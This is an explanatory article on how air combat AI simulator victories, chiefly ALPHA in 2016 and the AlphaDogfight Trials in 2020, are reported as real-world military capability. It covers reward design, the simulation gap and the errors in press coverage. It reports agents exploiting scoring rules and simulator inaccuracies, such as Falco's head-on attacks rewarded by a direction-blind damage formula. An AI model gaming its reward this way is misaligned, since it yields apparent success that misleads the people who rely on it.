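# How simulator victories are reported as real-world military AI capability

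## What a win in an air combat simulator can show

Air combat simulators model fights between aircraft. Air forces use them to train pilots and try out tactics, and researchers use them to build AI programs that fly and fight without a pilot. Some of these AI programs have beaten experienced humans. ALPHA defeated a retired US Air Force officer in 2016, and in 2020 another program beat an F-16 pilot 5–0 in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest organized by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. News reports and officials have often described such wins as if AI could now win real air combat.

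A win in an air combat simulator shows that one *agent*, the AI program that chooses an aircraft's actions, beat one opponent under one set of rules. Whether that result carries over to a real aircraft depends on the kind of fight, which parts of the simulator resemble the world, and what the agent had to do to score.

### Two kinds of air combat

Pilots can see another fighter at up to roughly 12 km on a clear day, depending on its size, according to Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024), in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*. Combat closer than that is *within visual range*, and most people call it a dogfight. Each pilot tries to get behind the other aircraft without overshooting it, trading height for speed and back again. This is close to a geometry problem, because nearly everything that matters is the position, speed and attitude of two aircraft. These change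 from one fraction of a second to the next, so fast reactions and exact numbers help a great deal.

In combat *beyond visual range*, typically over tens of kilometers, aircraft find each other by radar and other sensors and fight with missiles. It first appeared on a large scale in the Vietnam War and has since become the main form of air combat. It requires different skills from combat at close range. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) describes a pilot who must judge whether a radar track is good enough to act on, ration a few missiles, keep supporting a missile after launch, and evade the opponent's missiles. Information is partial, many decisions are irreversible, and the outcome becomes clear only later. Careless use of a sensor can also reveal the aircraft that carries it.

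So skill at one kind of combat is weak evidence of skill at the other. Yet dogfighting was the most common learning task in the 24 groups of studies that Gorton and colleagues surveyed, and only a few groups covered when to use radar or countermeasures.

### Inside a combat simulator

A combat simulator has at least five parts:

- Flight dynamics: equations for how each aircraft responds to its controls.
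- Sensors: a model of what each side can detect. Many simulators skip this and give the agent *perfect state information*, meaning exact, noise-free data on the position, speed and attitude of both aircraft.
- Weapons: a model of the *weapons engagement zone*, the region in which a weapon can hit, and of what happens to a target inside it.
- Opponents: a script, another agent or a person.
- Scoring rules: what counts as a hit, a win and the end of a fight.

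A simulator can be realistic in one part and crude in another, because each part has to be built separately. Sun and Tan's simulator uses detailed flight models of the F-15, F-16, F/A-18 and F-22, but its radar and missile data are simplified, and its treatment of electronic warfare, communications, weather and terrain is incomplete. In a Brazilian simulator, described in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026), Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama equipped simulated F-16s with radar, radar warning receivers, datalinks and six missiles each, but held every aircraft at constant altitude. They write that the result does not yet support claims about autonomy in three dimensions. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies close combat on a flat plane with perfect information, where a preset probability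 decides whether an aircraft in the firing zone is destroyed. This is a reasonable way to study tactics but a poor basis for claims about real fighters.

A win also depends on how the simulator's parts work together. In Sun and Tan's simulator, the agent only requests a heading, altitude and speed, and a separate flight controller moves the control surfaces. They trained one agent on the F-16 alone, then put it in a simulated F-22 for 960 fights against a scripted opponent. It won 80% of them with controller settings made for the F-22 and none with the F-16's settings. The agent and the opponent were the same both times, so neither figure measures the agent alone. The US Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for military testers, warns that models that testers have approved individually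 can still produce wrong results together because their assumptions differ.

### How an agent learns

Most recent agents learn by *reinforcement learning*, which is trial and error with a score. At each moment the agent receives a description of the situation and picks an action. The simulator returns the next situation and a number, the reward. After each batch of experience, the training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that led to higher rewards become more likely. The product is a policy, $\pi$, a rule for choosing an action in any situation. Training tries to maximize the policy's average total reward,

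$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\right]$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

That formula reflects what the designers wanted only as far as they managed to write it into $R_t$. The Brazilian work is a good example because its reward is so sensible. Two F-16s fought two others, and the learning side earned points for facing its opponents while they faced away, and for having a speed advantage while doing so. It earned nothing for shooting anyone down, and the team lists a term for the probability of a kill as future work. Brazilian fighter pilots who reviewed recordings recognized mutual support and coordinated maneuvers, so the reward seems to have been a decent stand-in for what the designers wanted. Still, the agents learned to gain favorable angles, which is not the same as shooting opponents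 down.

Training exploits errors in the physics in the same way. If a simulated jet loses too little speed in a tight turn, tight turns score better than they should, and training favors them without the agent needing to recognize the mistake. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that a policy can perform very well in simulation purely by exploiting such inaccuracies, and that moving it to a real machine can be dangerous. Evolutionary methods, which keep a population of candidate programs and breed from the best scorers, depend just as heavily on the score.

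### The steps from simulator to combat

Evidence that an agent can fight comes in steps, and each adds something that the step before it left out.

1. Constructive simulation. Software controls every aircraft. This step supplies quantity: on one desktop computer, Sun and Tan's simulator runs a one-against-one fight about 100 times faster than real time. It can show that an agent reliably beats certain opponents under certain rules.

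2. Human-in-the-loop simulation. A person controls at least one of the simulated aircraft. This adds an opponent who can adapt and try things that no programmer foresaw. But people tire, so there are few fights. The person also feels no acceleration and risks nothing, and may be new to a simulator in which the agent has spent its entire existence.

3. A real aircraft against a virtual opponent. The agent flies an actual jet while the enemy exists only as data. Now the air, the engine, the delays in the controls and the limits of the airframe are all real, and errors in the flight model show up. The enemy's position can still arrive as a perfect number.

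4. A real aircraft against a crewed one, under safety rules. This adds a second physical aircraft, with a human aboard who has something to lose. The rules keep the two apart and a *safety pilot* aboard the test aircraft can take control from the agent. Sensing may still be missing. The test pilot Gregory Search (2025), in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, notes that agents flying a modified F-16 received the opponent's data directly instead of finding the opponent with sensors. That data may amount to fewer than 100 values, where real sensors can deliver megabits per second, with false alarms and dropouts among them.

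5. Live weapons against a target drone. A real missile has to leave the aircraft, find an uncrewed target and destroy it. This tests the weapon and its connection to the agent, both of which the earlier steps can replace with a formula. The target may do little to defend itself.

6. Operational test. The U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* section defines this as a field test "under realistic combat conditions". The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.98* (2024), its instruction on such testing, adds that typical military users must operate the system. So the question is no longer whether the agent can fly well, but whether an ordinary unit can carry out its mission with it, including against interference.

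7. Combat. The enemy chooses the time and place, and may have weapons that nobody on the other side has modeled.

Title 10 of the U.S. Code bars major weapon programs from going beyond low-rate initial production until they complete an initial operational test. An assessment based only on computer modeling or simulation does not count as an operational test.

Higher steps on the list do not always replace the lower ones. Simulation can include enemy weapons that testers cannot obtain and battles too large or dangerous to stage. The Department of Defense manual allows approved simulations to supplement an operational test for those reasons. A flight test can also be narrower than the simulation that came before it. One careful flight against a cooperative opponent covers very few of the situations an agent met in training.

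### The simulation gap and construct validity

The *simulation gap* is the difference between how a system performs in a simulator and how it performs in the field. Aljalbout and colleagues, who use the name "performance gap", define it as

$$G(\pi) = \left|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\right|$$

that is, the difference between the same policy's average score in the two places. They keep this apart from the "reality gap", the difference between the simulated and the real environment. The distinction is useful, since an agent that tolerates errors can do well in the field after training in a crude simulator, and an agent that exploits one small flaw can fail after training in an excellent one. The formula also has an awkward consequence for air combat. Computing the gap takes a value for $J_{\text{real}}$, and until agents fight real enemies, testers can measure only pieces of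 it.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where an intelligence test, for example, might actually measure schooling. It is separate from the simulation gap. If an agent won a gun duel between two jets in a flawless simulator, each with perfect state information, and then won the same duel in real jets with the same data feed, the simulation gap would be zero. The claim "AI can win air combat" would still be unsupported, because the test never involved missiles, radar, wingmen or an enemy who hides.

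*Physical AI* (2026), a text on AI in robotics, describes an "objective gap", in which simulated success is not real success. In its example, a robot gets credit for inserting a part to the right depth, although the part would not hold in a real fixture. The same problem can arise in air combat if a simulator's scoring rules award a kill for keeping the nose on the target, since that might not bring down a real aircraft.

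Military testers have a rule to approve a simulation only for a stated purpose. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) says that this approval is not "a broad acceptance of the model" for any use, and that a simulation can only approximate the real system, however much a program spends on it.

### Two ways to misread a win

The more common error is to treat a win at the first or second step as if it came from the sixth or seventh. Large numbers of wins support that reading less than they seem to. The guidebook separates statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as testers repeat a trial, from knowledge uncertainty, which shrinks only when they collect data under new conditions. Its example of knowledge uncertainty is a foreign weapon whose performance nobody knows. A million more simulated fights would measure an agent's win rate in that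 simulator very precisely without reducing the uncertainty about its chances against that weapon.

It is also a mistake to dismiss a win because it happened "only in a simulator". Aljalbout and colleagues report that agents trained in simulation have outperformed human champions at racing real, small quadrotor drones. How far this precedent applies to air combat is debatable. Racing differs from fighting, and according to Search, differences in speed and maneuverability probably rule out conclusions about fighters from drone simulations. But the precedent does show that simulator results can carry over to real aircraft, so a simulator win is a reason, sometimes a strong one, to run the next test.

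Most of the studies that Gorton and colleagues reviewed aim to give pilots better opponents in simulated training. These agents are meant to be used in a simulator, so the simulation gap almost disappears. Their value depends on whether pilots learn more from fighting them, which a win alone doesn't show.

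## ALPHA, 2016: an AI opponent for training that was reported as a combat pilot

In June 2016 the University of Cincinnati announced that an AI program, ALPHA, had repeatedly shot down a retired Air Force colonel, Gene Lee, in a simulator. ALPHA's aircraft fired missiles from beyond visual range, but within a week reporters were writing about dogfights, which are fought at close range. Lee had made his career as an air battle manager, an officer who directs fighters from a radar station or a radar aircraft. At the time, ALPHA served mainly as a simulated enemy for pilots to practice against.

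ALPHA came from Psibernetix, a tiny Ohio company that worked with the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). The company's founder, Nick Ernest, had developed the underlying method as a doctoral student at the university. *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control* (2016), by Ernest, Cohen and four co-authors, including Lee, gives the fullest account of the program and includes most of the limits that later coverage left out.

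### A tree of small rule systems

ALPHA runs on *fuzzy logic*, in which a statement can be partly true. A conventional rule has to treat an enemy aircraft as either near or far. A fuzzy system can treat it as 75% near and 25% at medium distance, apply the rules for both cases and blend their answers. One common way to blend them is a weighted average,

$$y = \frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $y_i$ is the answer that rule $i$ gives and $w_i$ is the degree to which that rule applies.

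The rules read almost like English. In one of the paper's examples, the aircraft fires if the launch computer's confidence is moderate and kill-shot accuracy is very high. A fighter pilot who disagrees with a rule like that can ask a programmer to change it.

A complete fuzzy system needs a rule for every combination of inputs, and ALPHA took in more than 150 inputs, including positions, speeds, estimated missile ranges and the number of shots the enemy had fired. Even with only three categories per input, a single system would need $3^{150}$ rules, or roughly $4 \times 10^{71}$. Ernest and Cohen avoided this with a *genetic fuzzy tree*, which splits the problem among many small systems that pass their results to one another. For comparison, about 75 systems with three inputs each could reduce 150 inputs to one output with only about 2,000 rules in total.

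The drawback is that a small system can't respond to a combination of inputs unless it receives them together. Ernest and Cohen acknowledge this risk but think good design can reduce or even eliminate it.

ALPHA's tree had branches for high-level tactics, firing, evasion, situational awareness and defensiveness. Where the designers already knew the best solution to part of the problem, they wrote it in directly.

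### From inputs to a decision

The defensiveness branch estimates how much danger each of ALPHA's aircraft is in from each threat. It has two layers.

The first layer calculates an "effective range" from the horizontal distance between the two aircraft and both their altitudes. Altitude is included because a missile launched from higher up can usually fly farther. The second layer combines the effective range with the threat's bearing and turn rate, both relative to ALPHA's aircraft, and outputs a percentage from 0 to 100.

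Suppose, with invented numbers, that one rule gives a defensiveness of 90% for a close threat that is turning in, and another gives 50% for the same threat at medium range. If the effective range counts as 75% close and 25% medium, the weighted average is 80%.

If an enemy missile is in the air and its target is unknown, the defensiveness percentage alone determines which aircraft begin to evade. An aircraft also fires a missile defensively once the percentage passes a threshold. Other branches use the percentage to plan evasive maneuvers, change the angle of approach and adjust the group's tactics.

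Ernest and Cohen describe one fight in which the human side (blue) attacked early and hard, yet ALPHA's red aircraft took no defensive shots. "Effectively, ALPHA has not felt threatened," they write. In the program, this means that a number had stayed below a threshold.

### How training tuned the rules

Psibernetix produced some of these rules with a training program called EVE, which began with a population of randomly generated ALPHAs. Each one flew missions in its own copy of the simulator and received a score. EVE bred the best scorers with one another to make a new population, then repeated the cycle. The university's announcement, *Beyond video games* (Reilly, 2016), reported that the training ran on a $500 consumer PC.

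The score covered more than kills, misses and losses. Two versions of ALPHA can both win a mission even though one stayed well out of danger and the other barely escaped. To favor the safer one, the designers continuously subtracted each red aircraft's defensiveness, an estimate of the danger it was in, from the score. Ernest and Cohen write that they designed the score "to completely capture the meaning of good behavior", which is an ambitious goal for any score. The same danger estimate was also used to steer the aircraft, so if it underrated some kind of danger, training would do little to correct it until that danger led to the loss of a red aircraft.

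ALPHA first trained against the controller that AFRL had been using for its simulated enemies, and later against frozen versions of itself. Ernest and Cohen saw this as a weakness, because a human team might do something bizarre or even suicidal to confuse the program, and none of the training opponents behaved like that. So they built a simple interface that let people fly against ALPHA in-house, and adjusted the program afterwards.

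Lee also helped develop ALPHA's tactics. The first generation of ALPHA held its own against a blue side that ALPHA also controlled, but both sides often took heavy losses. Lee and Psibernetix then worked out tactics to make up for red's weaker missiles, exploit blue's mistakes and use red's larger numbers. After those changes, red could destroy the whole blue side with few or no losses. The program that beat Lee therefore combined evolved behavior, manual corrections and tactics he had helped develop.

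### The simulated fight

The fights took place in AFSIM, a combat simulator that Boeing delivered to AFRL in 2013, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Ernest and Cohen call it an "extreme-fidelity" environment in their abstract. It modeled sensing more realistically than many research simulators do. ALPHA received data from simulated sensors, with noise and possible failures, and did not know in advance how many enemies it faced. But the aircraft models did not represent any real aircraft type. ALPHA moved the aircraft and fired their missiles, while control over more complex sensors was still future work. Ernest told Reilly that the aerodynamic and sensor models needed to become more realistic.

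The mission that the paper analyzes began with the two sides 54 nautical miles (100 km) apart:

| | Red, under ALPHA | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 4 | 2 |
| Missiles on each aircraft | 4 medium-range | 4 long-range and 4 short-range |
| Support from a radar aircraft | No | Yes |
| Mechanical performance of the aircraft | Same as blue | Same as red |

Many news reports correctly mentioned red's handicaps. Blue could shoot from farther away, and its radar aircraft could see in every direction. But red had twice as many aircraft. In a fight that stayed beyond visual range, blue's short-range missiles were of little use, so red had 16 useful missiles against blue's 8. Ernest and Cohen say red was given more aircraft partly to offset its weaknesses and partly to mirror training exercises.

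ALPHA's best tactics used those numbers. In one, the two outer red aircraft climb and approach from wide angles while the two in the middle slow down. One outer aircraft fires a missile that only has to make blue turn away. If it fires too early, blue can pick another escape route, and if it fires too late, it is already within range of blue's missiles. The other outer aircraft then fires twice. Its launch computer rates these shots as easy to dodge, but it does not account for the first missile, which has cut off blue's best escape route. If both outer aircraft fail, the middle two move in.

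This is clever, but very different from the turning fight most people picture when they hear that a machine outflew a pilot.

### What Lee's defeats show

Lee could easily beat AFRL's older controller. In October 2015, he flew repeatedly against a mature version of ALPHA and never scored a kill. ALPHA shot him down every time, after long engagements. He called it "the most aggressive, responsive, dynamic and credible AI" he had seen, and told Reilly that hours-long sessions left him "drained and mentally exhausted".

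The comparison with the older controller is the most useful result. The same person beat that controller easily and lost every time to ALPHA, so ALPHA was very probably the better opponent, which is what the project set out to build.

It is much harder to say how ALPHA compared with good human crews. For a start, Ernest and Cohen give no number of trials. If someone loses $n$ fights out of $n$, and the fights are independent, the highest true chance of winning that is still compatible with the record at the usual 95% level is

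$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For five straight losses that is about 45%. For fifty it is about 6%. "Repeated attempts" could mean either.

Lee's controls may also have limited him. People who used the in-house interface had "a modest, but reasonable, amount of control" over two blue aircraft, and Ernest and Cohen don't say whether Lee used the same one. If he did, he alone was controlling two fighters through a simple interface against a program that controlled four. A real blue side would have at least one pilot in each aircraft and a crew in the radar plane.

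Lee was a more relevant opponent than some later corrections to the story might suggest. He had graduated from the Air Force's Fighter Weapons School, taught enemy tactics, and taken part in thousands of intercepts, some of them in fighter cockpits. Fights beyond visual range are about positioning, timing and missile reach, which are an air battle manager's daily concerns. He was not independent of the project, though, since he had helped shape ALPHA's tactics and co-wrote the paper that reported his defeats. Knowing those tactics should have helped him, which makes the losses more impressive. But an outsider might have tried things that neither Lee nor the programmers had thought of, and Ernest and Cohen had named unanticipated tactics as ALPHA's likely weak point.

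The paper appeared in the open-access *Journal of Defense Management*, which accepted it three months after receiving it and published it three days later. Ernest and Cohen call it a white paper, describe its findings as preliminary, and leave formal results to "future publications". The journal's reviewers had no table of wins and losses to check.

### Tests with twelve more pilots

Better evidence came later, in a less formal setting. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Ernest told a conference in London that 12 fighter pilots had flown simulated battles with and against ALPHA. ALPHA was now severely restricted. Its aircraft could pull only 1.9 g in a turn, which is very little for a fighter, and accelerated at about three-quarters the rate of a Honda Odyssey minivan. Their top speed was 200 knots lower than that of the pilots' aircraft, and they again had shorter-range missiles and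 no radar aircraft. ALPHA still scored "numerous wins" with four aircraft against two and with two against two.

Unlike Lee, these opponents were fighter pilots, and some of the fights had equal numbers on each side, which removes the most obvious objection to the 2015 result. But "numerous" is given without a total, and it doesn't mean "all", so the perfect record seems to apply only to the fights with Lee.

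ALPHA's wins with handicapped aircraft are hard to interpret. Its timing and teamwork may have been so good that it could win with aircraft that hardly turned. Or hard turns and high speed may have given little advantage in this simulator, or the pilots may have struggled with unfamiliar controls. Testers could have distinguished between these explanations by having the same pilots fight each other, with one side in the slow jets. If the slow side often won without ALPHA, then ALPHA's wins would be better evidence of how the simulator worked than of the program's skill.

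Ernest did not oversell it. "This is not reality," he told the audience, and he called the results "an interesting data point".

### From the paper to the headlines

The paper gave reporters some material for a bigger story. Ernest and Cohen wrote that ALPHA was "already a deadly opponent to face", and they looked forward to mixed squadrons in which aircraft under ALPHA "would happily volunteer" for risky tactics. But they wrote that ALPHA was "currently a simulation tool".

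Reilly kept much of this caution. In the announcement, Reilly described Lee as an instructor and air battle manager, explained that his advice had gone directly into the program, and called ALPHA a research tool. Reilly did not use the word "dogfight" or the phrase "beyond visual range", and left out the four-against-two odds. Much of the text is about future AI wingmen, and it ends with Kelly Cohen, the Cincinnati professor who had supervised Ernest, comparing the work to the computer Deep Blue's chess match with Garry Kasparov.

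Reilly also reported ALPHA as faster than the paper did. According to Ernest and Cohen, ALPHA needed 6.5 milliseconds on average to take in all the sensor data, build a picture of the situation and revise its plans for four aircraft. It took less than one millisecond only when they excluded the time spent handling data. Reilly reported that the entire process, including sensor data, took less than a millisecond, and added that ALPHA could coordinate a plan more than 250 times faster than its opponents could blink, a comparison still in use in 2019.

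After that, four things changed in the retelling.

Reports described ALPHA's missile combat as a dogfight. The Washington Times (2016) wrote of "simulated dogfights", Discover of a "dogfight simulator" and Raspberry Pi, the maker of small computers, of a "head-to-head dogfight simulation". The wording matters because readers came away believing that ALPHA had shown a dogfighting ability that nobody had tested.

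Some news reports mistakenly called Lee a fighter pilot, and some headlines implied that ALPHA had beaten several people. AVweb's *Artificial Intelligence Outflies A Fighter Pilot* described him as "an expert fighter pilot". Engadget's *Combat AI beats the Air Force's top tactical experts* (2016) used the plural in its headline but referred to "one of the Air Force's top tactical experts" in its first sentence. HotHardware made both errors in its headline, *Skynet Soars As AI Bot Destroys Top Gun Pilots In Dogfight Simulations*. The mistake about Lee's job is understandable because he had spent time in fighter cockpits.

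Several reports said that ALPHA could run on a Raspberry Pi, a $35 computer. The speeds in the paper came from one 3.2 GHz core of a desktop processor, and Ernest and Cohen report no run on anything smaller. DSIAC's *Genetic Fuzzy Tree AI Beats Tactical Experts in Combat Simulations* (2016), a US defense information center's version of the university's text, opens by saying that ALPHA won with no more processing power than a Raspberry Pi offers. Engadget was more careful, saying that ALPHA had trained on a $500 PC but could run on a Raspberry Pi. The Washington Times wrote that ALPHA "operates on" one. Psibernetix may well have managed this at some point, since Air & Space Forces Magazine also describes ALPHA as running on the device. Running on such a cheap computer is evidence of efficient code, but many readers probably took it as a sign that the program was nearly ready to install in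 a jet.

Press coverage presented ALPHA, a training opponent, as a future combat pilot. International Business Times UK's headline, *Fighter pilot AI proves unbeatable in aerial combat*, did not mention the simulator. Defence IQ's *Advances in AI could put future fighter pilots out of work* focused on pilots' jobs. Design News' *AI Beats Elite Fighter Pilots, Can Run on a Raspberry Pi* (2016) reported that ALPHA won "even when it is outnumbered", although ALPHA had the larger side in the paper's main mission.

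Discover and International Business Times UK also merged two separate tests. Reilly had reported that ALPHA beat experts other than Lee while its aircraft's speed, turning, missiles and sensors were deliberately limited. Both outlets said those limits applied to the fights with Lee, which produced a single unquantified result that looked stronger than either of the original two.

Several journalists did report the limits of the result, sometimes under a headline that ignored them. The headline of Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence Drone Defeats Fighter Pilot* (2016) is wrong about both the drone and the pilot, but the article correctly calls Lee a battle manager and says all the missile fights took place beyond visual range. It also quotes Dave Deptula, an early leader of the Air Force's work on drones, who judged that the capability "isn't ready for prime time in a fighter yet".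 We Are The Mighty's *Artificial intelligence wasted a veteran fighter pilot* mentions dogfights in its headline, but explains that Lee helped to guide the programming. It also raises a good technical objection, that ALPHA's tactics depended on close coordination between its aircraft but it had not fought with the signals between them jammed.

The Verge's headline, *Ai pilot defeats human combat instructor in simulated air battles*, was accurate about both the opponent and the setting, and the article reported Ernest's view that the simulator's aerodynamics could be more realistic. Discover made Top Gun jokes but also said that fully autonomous fighter drones were probably some way off. Ernest gave the plainest description of ALPHA to the Cincinnati radio station WVXU, calling it "just a very high-tech controller for a very specific problem."

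### What became of ALPHA

The French defense and aerospace company Thales bought Psibernetix in June 2019. Avionics International's *Thales Acquires Artificial Intelligence Company Psibernetix* (2019) reported that the terms were secret and that Ernest would stay. Thales' press release said that ALPHA had "consistently defeated the world's top pilots in simulated air combat". *Discover the key to mission readiness in the air*, Thales' promotional text for a trade show that December, called them "Top Gun pilots" and said the technology had consistently beaten them even when "severely handicapped". The public record for these claims consists of an unspecified number of wins against Lee and the "numerous wins" over 12 pilots.

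Thales also wanted the company because it hoped to sell AI that regulators could certify for safety-critical use, and ALPHA's readable rules are suited to checking. Ernest had told Breaking Defense that Psibernetix could prove mathematically that the AI would not do anything bad. The method in the paper supports a narrower claim. It converts the fuzzy rules into logical statements, and a program then checks these against a list of required properties for every possible starting condition at once. That could show, for example, that a set of rules never orders a shot at an aircraft labeled friendly, but not that the sensors had applied the label correctly or that ALPHA's tactics would work against a real enemy.

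The first product Thales demonstrated was another training opponent. Its engineers connected Psibernetix's tools to the flight simulator X-Plane and trained a simulated enemy that could react to a pilot instead of following a script. They wanted the pilot to believe that the opponent was human. Chris Cunningham, one of the engineers, told Avionics International (2019) that the new software was "almost like a complete redesign and a rework" of what the Air Force had used. Lee's defeats by the old ALPHA are therefore only indirect evidence about its successor.

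Ernest and Cohen promised formal results, but these seem never to have appeared. They would have shown how often ALPHA beats trained pilots and under which conditions, which is still an open question a decade later.

Ernest is now chief architect at Thales Avionics. The University of Cincinnati's *UC celebrates partnership with Thales* (2026) credits him with AI that can outmaneuver fighter pilots "in simulations", and Thales's speaker page for him describes ALPHA as a system for beyond-visual-range combat "within simulated environments". The university was less careful in 2020, when its article "UC engineers create AI that can beat pilots in dogfights" cited ALPHA as proof that AI could "outwit human reflexes in a dogfight". That same year, a different program beat an F-16 pilot in simulated dogfights, under rules very different from ALPHA's.

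## The AlphaDogfight Trials, 2020: what the 5–0 result measured

On August 20, 2020, an AI agent called Falco beat an F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated gunfights streamed live on YouTube. "Dogfight" was an accurate term for these close-range, one-on-one fights, but not for ALPHA's earlier long-range missile combat.

The match ended the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between eight teams that had begun the previous September. DARPA ran the trials as a lead-in to a larger program, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), which it hoped would persuade pilots to trust an AI with close combat while they directed the wider battle. Heron Systems, a company of about 30 people, built Falco. DARPA identified the pilot only by the call sign "Banger".

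Two papers on the contest are by people who were involved in it. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) comes from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which built the simulator and hosted the events. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) describes the runner-up, an agent from the defense company Lockheed Martin. Its co-authors include Dan Javorsek, the Air Force colonel who ran the trials for DARPA.

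### The rules

APL based the simulator on JSBSim, an open-source flight model, which it set up to behave like an F-16. An agent could move the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle 50 times per simulated second. It received perfect state information, plus each aircraft's remaining "health". An aircraft lost if it dropped below 1,000 ft, and a fight that reached 300 seconds was a draw.

Nobody fired a shot. Each aircraft had a weapons engagement zone in the shape of a cone ahead of its nose, 2° wide and reaching from 500 to 3,000 ft. An opponent inside the cone lost health at a rate that depended only on the distance $d$ in feet:

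$$D = \frac{3000 - d}{2500} \text{ per second}$$

| Distance | Health lost per second | Radius of the cone |
|---|---|---|
| 500 ft | 1.0 | 9 ft |
| 1,000 ft | 0.8 | 17 ft |
| 2,000 ft | 0.4 | 35 ft |
| 2,500 ft | 0.2 | 44 ft |
| 3,000 ft | 0 | 52 ft |

If an undamaged aircraft has a health of 1, as the formula suggests, an attacker 1,000 ft away needs to hold its aim for 1.25 seconds to win.

A real gun is harder to use. Bullets take time to arrive, so the pilot has to aim at where the target will be. In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, the commander lists three things a pilot must work out continuously: the plane in which the target is moving, the range, and how far ahead to aim. In the simulator, pointing the nose straight at the other aircraft was enough. The cone also had no trigger. Benjamin Bell, Falco's lead developer, said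 in Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI’s Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans* that this was because an agent gets very little data to learn when to fire.

### Why head-on attacks paid

Fighter pilots traditionally try to get behind an opponent, where they can shoot and the opponent can't. Falco usually flew straight at its opponent and tried to win in the first few seconds.

The damage formula helps to explain this. It contains no term for direction, so a second of good aim from the front counted as much as a second from behind. Suppose two aircraft fly directly at each other with a closing speed of $v$ feet per second, and one keeps its aim perfect from 3,000 ft down to 500 ft. The damage it does in that pass is

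$$\frac{1}{v}\int_{500}^{3000} \frac{3000-d}{2500}\,\mathrm{d}d = \frac{1250}{v}$$

Two aircraft flying head-on at 500 mph each close at about 1,470 feet per second. A perfect pass at that speed lasts 1.7 seconds and removes 85% of the opponent's health. At about 425 mph each, one perfect pass is enough for a kill. Getting behind a competent opponent can take minutes and may never happen.

Both aircraft can shoot during a head-on pass and face the same risk, so the one with the steadier aim wins, and steady aim was Falco's great strength. Bell told Aviation Week that in many of the fights with Lockheed's agent, both aircraft were nose-on and doing damage, and Heron won in the fractions of a second when Lockheed's aim slipped out of the cone.

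A pilot has good reason to avoid this kind of attack, because the two jets may collide, or the pilot may destroy the enemy at very short range and fly into the wreckage. The Center for Public Integrity reported that Heron's agent sometimes veered away within 100 ft of a collision. Pope and colleagues list only two ways for an aircraft to lose health, damage from the cone and dropping below the floor, so debris did no damage in the simulation.

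Heron's agents learned the tactic in training; nobody programmed it. Brett Darcey, the company's vice president, said in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020) that Heron rewarded its agents mainly for pointing at the target and for their distance from it. As the agents became good at conventional maneuvering, more of their fights ended in draws, and the agents that opened with a head-on shot rose to the top. The tactic worked under the scoring rules, but whether it is also a good way to fight depends on what those rules left out.

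### How the agents learned

Lockheed published a detailed description of its agent, PHANG-MAN, which consisted of four neural networks. Three could fly the aircraft, and the fourth chose among them ten times a second.

The first network was trained to reach the "control zone", an area behind the opponent from which the opponent can't shake off an attacker. Fighter pilots helped design its reward. The reward for the other two networks, both shooters, ignored which way the opponent was facing, so they learned to attack from any side, including the front. One took the shots that did the most damage, even if they left it exposed, while the other accepted smaller gains if it could stay in a scoring position.

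All four networks learned by a method called soft actor-critic, which adds a bonus for variety to the usual reward:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + \alpha \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\mathcal{H}$ measures how unpredictable the policy's choice is in situation $s_t$, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of this unpredictability bonus. The bonus keeps an agent from settling too early on the first tactic that works.

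The contest's score alone would have given PHANG-MAN little to learn from at the start, because an untrained agent almost never gets an opponent inside a 2° cone. Lockheed therefore added smaller rewards for useful steps, such as turning toward the opponent, and penalties for flying too low. PHANG-MAN fought easy scripted opponents first. Once it won more than half of those fights, it also faced tougher ones, including its own earlier versions and imitations of rival teams' agents. It trained against thirty opponents besides itself and faced the hardest ones most often. The flying networks took up to a month to train and the selector up to a week.

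One of Lockheed's training choices backfired. Fights often ended almost as soon as one aircraft got the other in its cone, so the agents got little practice at shooting. The team therefore multiplied both aircraft's health by ten when it trained the shooters. Pope and colleagues suspect that this taught PHANG-MAN to give up a good shot to be better placed for the next one, when in the real contest there was often no next shot. The agent also had no information about its opponent's remaining health, so it could break off when it was about to win.

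Heron began with the same method as Lockheed. After its agents stopped improving, the company switched in about February or March 2020 to proximal policy optimization, which limits how far each training update can change the agent. Falco trained against a league of 102 agents with different rewards, networks and ways of handling the controls. It also moved its controls only about ten times a second, although the simulator allowed fifty. In Bell's view, this made its flying smoother and its aim better, because the agent had to commit to a path that would keep the opponent in the cone.

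Aviation Week reported that this training took "billions of dogfights", but the true number must be far smaller. Darcey put Falco's total flight time at 31 years, or about 980 million seconds, so billions of dogfights would have had to last less than a second each. Heron also counted at least four billion training steps, and Darcey thought each was a tenth of a second. Four billion such steps make only about 13 years, so Heron's figures don't quite agree with each other. Thirty-one years is far more practice than any pilot gets, and Falco had all of it in the simulator where the match took place.

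### A difference in the sixth decimal place

When Lockheed's engineers moved their agent to a computer with a different type of graphics chip, they found that identical networks with identical inputs gave outputs that differed by about one part in a million. Pope and colleagues suspect that the chips round numbers differently, though they did not establish the cause. These differences fed back into the flight model fifty times a second, and the two simulations drifted apart until some wins became losses and vice versa.

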